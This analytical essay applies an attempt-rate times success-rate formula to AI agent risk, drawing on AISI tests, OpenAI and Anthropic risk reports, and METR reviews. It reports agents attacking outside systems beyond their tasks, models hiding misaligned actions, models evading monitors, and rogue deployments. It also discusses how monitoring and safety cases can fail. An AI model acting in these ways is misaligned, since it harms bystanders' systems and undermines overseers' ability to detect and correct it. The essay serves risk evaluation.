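A company about to release a model has one decision to make and two kinds of evidence to base it on. The arithmetic for combining them is short. Suppose an agent makes a harmful attempt in a share *a* of its runs, and a share *c* of those attempts end in completed harm. The chance that a single run ends in harm is then *a* × *c*. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one completed harm in *n* runs is

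1 − (1 − *ac*)^*n*

If a model attempts a harmful action in 10% of runs and succeeds in 10% of those attempts, one run in a hundred ends in harm on average, and the chance of at least one harm in 100 runs is about 63%.

When the chance of harm across *n* runs is small, it is close to *n* × *a* × *c*, where *a* is the attempt rate and *c* is the success rate. Halving the attempt rate therefore helps as much as halving the success rate. The chance is zero if either rate is zero, but otherwise enough runs will make harm almost certain.

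Both rates must come from the same model under the same conditions, and *c* must be the success rate of attempts the model makes unprompted. A cyber range doesn't measure this, because testers order the attack and give the agent a clear goal and many hours to reach it. An agent that attacks a stranger's software project because it is stuck on another task may misunderstand its target and have little budget left. Multiplying an attempt rate from simulated office work by a success rate from Zero Energy would give a number that doesn't describe any model in a real situation.

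### A worked example

The July 2026 tests at the UK AI Security Institute are a rare public source for both the attempt rate and the success rate, because the agents chose to act and the targets were real. Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in 9 of 43 runs, so the attempt rate *a* is about 0.21. If each of those nine runs counts as one attempt and none counts as a completed harm, the observed success rate *c* is zero, but the true rate could still be quite high. At a true rate of 28%, all nine attempts would fail about 5% of the time (0.72^9), so 28% is the 95% upper bound.

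The table shows the chance of at least one completed harm for several values of *c*, all of which are compatible with nine failures.

| Assumed success rate per attempt | 10 runs | 100 runs | 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 2% | 19% |
| 1% | 2% | 19% | 88% |
| 10% | 19% | 88% | over 99% |
| 28% | 45% | over 99% | over 99% |

This is an illustration, not a forecast, because nobody has measured *c* for these attacks and the 1% in the second row is a guess. The evidence from July is consistent with anything from a negligible chance of harm over 100 runs to near certainty.

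The result also depends on what counts as harm. An evaluator who counted the malicious code that briefly ran in a bystander's isolated environment would put *c* at one in nine, or 11%, and the chance over 100 runs at about 90%.

More testing would narrow the range only slowly. To bring the upper bound on *c* down to 1%, testers would need 299 attempts without a success, which would take about 1,400 runs at Mythos 5's attempt rate. On the open internet, those attempts would be about 300 attacks on real people. If testers simulated the targets instead, the successes and failures would also be simulated.

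We can estimate how often runs end in harm without separating the two rates. None of the 43 runs was harmful, which gives an upper bound of 6.7% per run. Separating the rates helps us predict the effect of a change. When researchers re-created the most serious July case and added an explicit one-paragraph prohibition, Mythos 5 continued its attack in 12% of runs, down from 100%. If a prohibition cut the overall attempt rate by the same proportion, and *c* were 1%, the chance of harm over 1,000 runs would fall from 88% to about 22%, which is still far too high for most purposes.

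### Where the formula breaks down

Some of the July runs were not independent, because later agents reused accounts and files that an earlier one had left online. Such sharing can raise *c*, as it did among the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. It also makes successes cluster. Suppose 1,000 runs are split into ten groups of 100, and the runs in each group all succeed or all fail. If the average success rate stays the same, the chance of at least one harm falls from 88% to about 2%, but harms would come 100 at a time. The formula gives only the chance of one or more harms, so it would make the grouped runs look much safer.

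A single value of *c* is also misleading when targets differ. Suppose 1% of targets are vulnerable to any attempt and the rest to none, so the average success rate is 1%. If each run picks a new target at random, the chance of at least one success over 1,000 runs is still 88%. If every run goes after the same target, the chance is only about 1%, which is the chance that this target is vulnerable. An agent trying to steal its own weights may have only one target, while an agent trying to get its code accepted by any software project can search thousands for a careless one.

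AISI ran its tests with open internet access and the developers' filters switched off, and some of its prompts were faulty. It wrote that it could not yet say how likely such behaviour is in other contexts. If ordinary use cut the attempt rate a hundredfold and *c* stayed at 1%, the chance of harm over 1,000 runs would drop to about 2%. But people run popular models millions of times, and over a million runs the formula would again make harm nearly certain. AISI saw no clear indication of similar activity outside testing, so either the product of the two rates is far smaller in ordinary use, or such attempts go unnoticed.

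### Thresholds based on capability

OpenAI deals with the uncertainty about *a* by leaving *a* out of its ratings. Its Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, sorts models by what they can do. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the "Critical" level for GPT-6 Astra, which it had not yet released. It acted on that doubt without waiting for the remaining tests, pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training and evaluation.

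OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September, although Astra had never gone after forbidden targets in tests based on the Hugging Face incident, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so more than half the time. For models this capable, OpenAI requires safeguards against both misuse by people and unauthorised action by the model itself. In the formula, the rating is equivalent to setting *a* to 1.

That is about right for misuse, because the attacker supplies the attempt and can repeat it. OpenAI scores one of its tests this way. An automated attacker gets *n* attempts to persuade the model to give harmful help, and the model passes only if all of them fail. In a separate set of requests designed to get round the model's training, Astra refused 91.5% and Sol refused 59%. If each try were independent, someone with twenty tries against a 91.5% refusal rate would succeed at least once about 83% of the time,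 so it makes sense that OpenAI adds filters, monitoring and tighter limits for suspicious accounts.

A capability threshold is cruder for harm that a model starts by itself, because it puts a model that never attacks unasked under the same restrictions as one that often does. Such restrictions can also disrupt legitimate work. OpenAI warns that its checks may pause or stop defensive security work, for example, and long tasks that have little to do with security.

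A more serious problem is that models below the threshold can also do harm. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol "High", which is lower than Critical, but agents running Sol still took part in the Hugging Face intrusion. A moderately capable model that attacks often, in large numbers and with help, may do more damage than a stronger one that stays within its instructions, so ranking models by capability alone could misjudge which is more dangerous.

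OpenAI can answer that a rating sets only the minimum protection, and that the agents were tested without that protection. Its retrospective tests suggest that the safeguards in its public products at the time would have prevented the intrusion. On this account, the mistake was to exempt the agents' tests from those safeguards. After the incident, the company also paused some of its training for two weeks and held back certain larger runs for longer. It restarted the main one on 28 August under new security requirements.

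The answer supports using thresholds to trigger extra protection, but it doesn't justify treating a model below the threshold as safe to run without protection, which is roughly what happened in July.

Thresholds are also less objective than they look. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, the blogger thezvi expects AI companies to reword a threshold whenever a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He thinks they should honour the original threshold even then, because that is the point of committing in advance. Anthropic did revise two thresholds in its report, one for automated AI research and one for biological and chemical weapons.

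METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. So two informed parties can agree about the risk but disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold, which is the kind of dispute a fixed threshold was supposed to prevent.

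### Arguments from inability

In an argument from inability, *c* is close to zero, so *a* hardly matters. AISI designed its replication benchmark, RepliBench, partly to supply evidence for "inability-based safety cases", which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use because it lacks the ability to cause harm. Their great advantage is that nobody has to know what a model would choose to do when unobserved.

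Judging attempt rates and success rates together is getting harder. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic is less confident in its assessment of an unreleased model than in earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities".

*The Singapore Consensus* (2025) warned that current tests could not rule out a given harmful capability. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk on Anthropic's first report on sabotage risk, Bowman (2025) said that without monitoring, the models of the time could already "do a lot of quite scary things". He found the usual division of safety arguments into capability, alignment and control inadequate for those models.

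Defenders of inability arguments have responded by narrowing their claims. In its 2025 pilot report, Anthropic argued that its evidence about Claude Opus 4 was strongly reassuring about harms that would require long, highly reliable work without detection, but less reassuring about harms that could result from a one-off action. This distinction makes sense because errors add up over a long series of steps, whereas a one-off action such as deleting the wrong database takes only one command.

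METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* reached a similarly limited conclusion about "rogue deployments", in which agents run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR tested the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly start small rogue deployments but lacked the means to make them highly robust against security measures.

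Over the same period, Anthropic's argument shifted from what its models can't do to what they can't do unnoticed. The *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 claimed that the model was unable to undermine the tests of its own alignment, partly because of its limited reliability on complex tasks. The August 2026 report made a broader version its first claim, that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to evade the oversight meant to catch them.

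These narrower claims are more believable, but they go out of date quickly. METR itself expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months. An argument based on limited reliability on complex tasks would be weak if applied to OpenAI's Astra models, whose typical solutions to Zero Energy took 15 and 43 hours of unaided work.

Models are also getting better at hiding, at least at OpenAI. The OpenAI system card for Astra reports that the model controls its written reasoning better than Sol does and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When told to evade the company's monitors during sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary text, and infers that evasion may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. That limit would still rule out many complicated plots, but it is much less reassuring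 about one-off acts, which Anthropic's evidence already covered least well in 2025.

### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's reports combine three arguments: the models seldom try to do serious harm, they would find it hard to succeed, and safeguards would catch most of their attempts. According to Bowman, Anthropic's pilot identified nine representative pathways to catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) summarises the result as a very low but not negligible risk.

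The later reports covered worse behaviour. In April 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos Preview had been willing to take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks, and that earlier versions of the model had in rare cases actively hidden those actions. Anthropic did not think this implied a significantly higher risk of very harmful actions, and it rated the overall risk "very low", though higher than for previous models. By August the rating had risen to "low".

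Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out the reasoning as eight claims. According to thezvi, each part of the risk is the product of three factors: the probability that a kind of misalignment occurs, the expected harm if it does, and the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. This resembles *a* × *c*, but adds the severity of the harm and a separate term for safeguards. Anthropic describes these factors in words such as "low" and "very unlikely".

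One of its arguments is that a model that is bad at causing catastrophes would have to try many times before it succeeded, and monitors would probably catch at least one of those tries. This depends on the model's success rate being low. Suppose monitors have a 10% chance of catching each attempt, and staff stop the model for good once an attempt is caught. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the model succeeds before anyone stops it only about 9% of the time. If the success rate rises to 10%, the figure is about 53%, with the same monitors and the same propensity. The three lines of defence are therefore not independent, because monitoring is less useful against a more capable model.

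It can be hard to judge from outside how good the monitoring is, and thezvi doubts that Anthropic would notice a problem in time. The company had overlooked three break-ins among roughly 141,000 test runs until events at OpenAI prompted a review. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) discloses a fourth break-in, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026. Staff found it that August because, while collecting transcripts for METR, they came across a set that the review had missed.

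Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan selected 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. This is decent evidence that such intrusions are rare, although the 481 million must include a great many runs where no intrusion was possible. The missed cases came from tests run with an outside partner, while the argument about repeated attempts mainly concerns everyday use inside the company. These cases don't refute that argument, but they are a good reason to assume a lower detection rate than a company would estimate for itself.

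In its defence, Anthropic stresses that the models never stopped trying to solve the exercises they had been given. Their actions were misaligned but narrow in scope, which counts against the idea of a model with secret plans. This matters less to the organisations whose systems the models entered. It is also less reassuring because, in a test, Mythos 5 kept taking offensive actions after researchers changed the transcript to make it clearer that the setting was not a simulation.

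thezvi has a related objection to the August report, which is that its main scenario concerns a model that does harm on purpose. Most of what went wrong at OpenAI in July was incidental to the agents' attempts to pass a test.

The August report can be defended on the grounds that it is about catastrophes, which is a fair limit for one document to set. But its "low" rating then applies only to catastrophes and does not mean that incidents will be rare. Mythos 5, one of the two models the report chiefly covered, went out of bounds in 21% of its runs at AISI. The rating and that figure can both be right, because a break-in at one company or a malicious change to one software project need not be a catastrophe under Anthropic's definition.

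Outside reviews help, though some reviewers could check more than others. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered Opus 4.6, METR saw an unredacted version of the report and other material. It found the evidence generally clear, though more analysis would have helped in some places. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or removed parts of it, but made no redactions.

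Any of the four companies in METR's study could have withdrawn without the public knowing, and METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Reviewers working on these terms are better at finding weak reasoning than at finding missing facts.

### False precision, bounds and categories

The Singapore Consensus recommends measuring both what models can do and how inclined they are to do it. It calls the science of both "nascent" and says that measurements of AI risk generally lack standardisation, repeatability and precision. This is the most accurate description of the evidence, but it is of limited use to a company that has to decide whether to release a model before the science matures.

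The Consensus recognises that acting early may waste effort on a risk that never appears, while waiting for clear evidence may mean acting too late. It suggests borrowing methods from fields such as nuclear safety and aviation, where engineers map chains of events and combine expert judgements about accidents that haven't happened yet. It expects developers to need large safety margins until measurement improves.

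Those methods still require someone to estimate each link in the chain, which again raises the charge of false precision. thezvi accepts that Anthropic's three-factor product is true by definition but doubts that anyone can measure the factors. The worked example has the same problem, and multiplication makes it worse. If the July runs had been independent, the 95% interval for Mythos 5's attempt rate would be about 10% to 36%. With a success rate anywhere between zero and 28%, the share of runs ending in harm could be anything from zero to about 10%. Reporting "19%" for 100 runs without stating the guess behind it would overstate how much is known.

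One alternative is to report only bounds, such as the 6.7% ceiling on harmful runs. A bound relies only on the data and the assumption that the runs are comparable, but it is far too loose for rare disasters. To show with 95% confidence that the chance of harm over 1,000 runs is below 1%, testers would need about 300,000 runs with no completed harm. No one will do that for a serious attack, so a safety argument also has to rest on facts about the system, such as whether the agent's computer has any connection to the one that holds the weights.

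The other alternative is to use categories. METR sorted its evidence into means (what harmful actions agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed, given the safeguards), and gave its final judgement in words. Motive corresponds to *a*, while means and opportunity together determine *c*.

A verbal rating such as "low" may mean one in a hundred to one reader and one in a million to another, and nobody can later check whether it was correct. METR's verdict is more useful because it gives separate answers for two outcomes, starting a small rogue deployment and making it highly robust, so later events can count for or against it.

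The formula is still useful for checking an argument. For example, it shows that a tenfold drop in the attempt rate doesn't improve overall safety if the company also runs ten times as many agents. The judgement itself is better expressed as a bound when counts are available, and otherwise as a category tied to a named outcome.

### What evaluators should report

The most basic way to improve any of these approaches is to record how far each attempt got. In a letter to Anthropic about its security incidents, the office of US Representative Casar asked how one of the company's models had tried to obtain funds "and how close it came to succeeding". It would also help to record what stopped the attempt, whether that was a lack of skill, a technical barrier or, as in UK AISI's July tests, an alert human.

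Evaluators also need to state the exact version of the model, its tools, instructions and budget, which safeguards were on, and the total number of runs, including the uneventful ones. The attempt rate can't be calculated without that total. According to the same letter, Anthropic had not fully explained which models, dates and types of test its review of 141,006 runs covered.

OpenAI provides a good example of stating the conditions behind a result. When it published Sol's high attempt rate, it noted that the figure described behaviour without cyber safeguards, not normal use. Six days after releasing Astra, it revised the system card to explain how its tests related to the model's training, and added that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

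Testers should check before a test that the agent can solve the task in the intended way. UK AISI is adding such checks after the faulty prompts in its July tests. If a task is accidentally impossible, the attempt rate may rise, and an able model will look incapable of the task. Testers may still want to use impossible tasks deliberately, as OpenAI did in its tests based on the Hugging Face incident, but they should report those results separately.

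Finally, results need an expiry date. Anthropic's pilot report set conditions under which its conclusions would also apply to a later model. Claude Opus 4.1 met them, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not. METR chose to repeat its assessment periodically, whether or not a company had released anything, and tentatively planned the next round for late 2026.

A new tool can matter as much as a new model, since it may let an agent complete something it could previously only attempt. Permissions also need review. UK AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it admits that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models became more capable.
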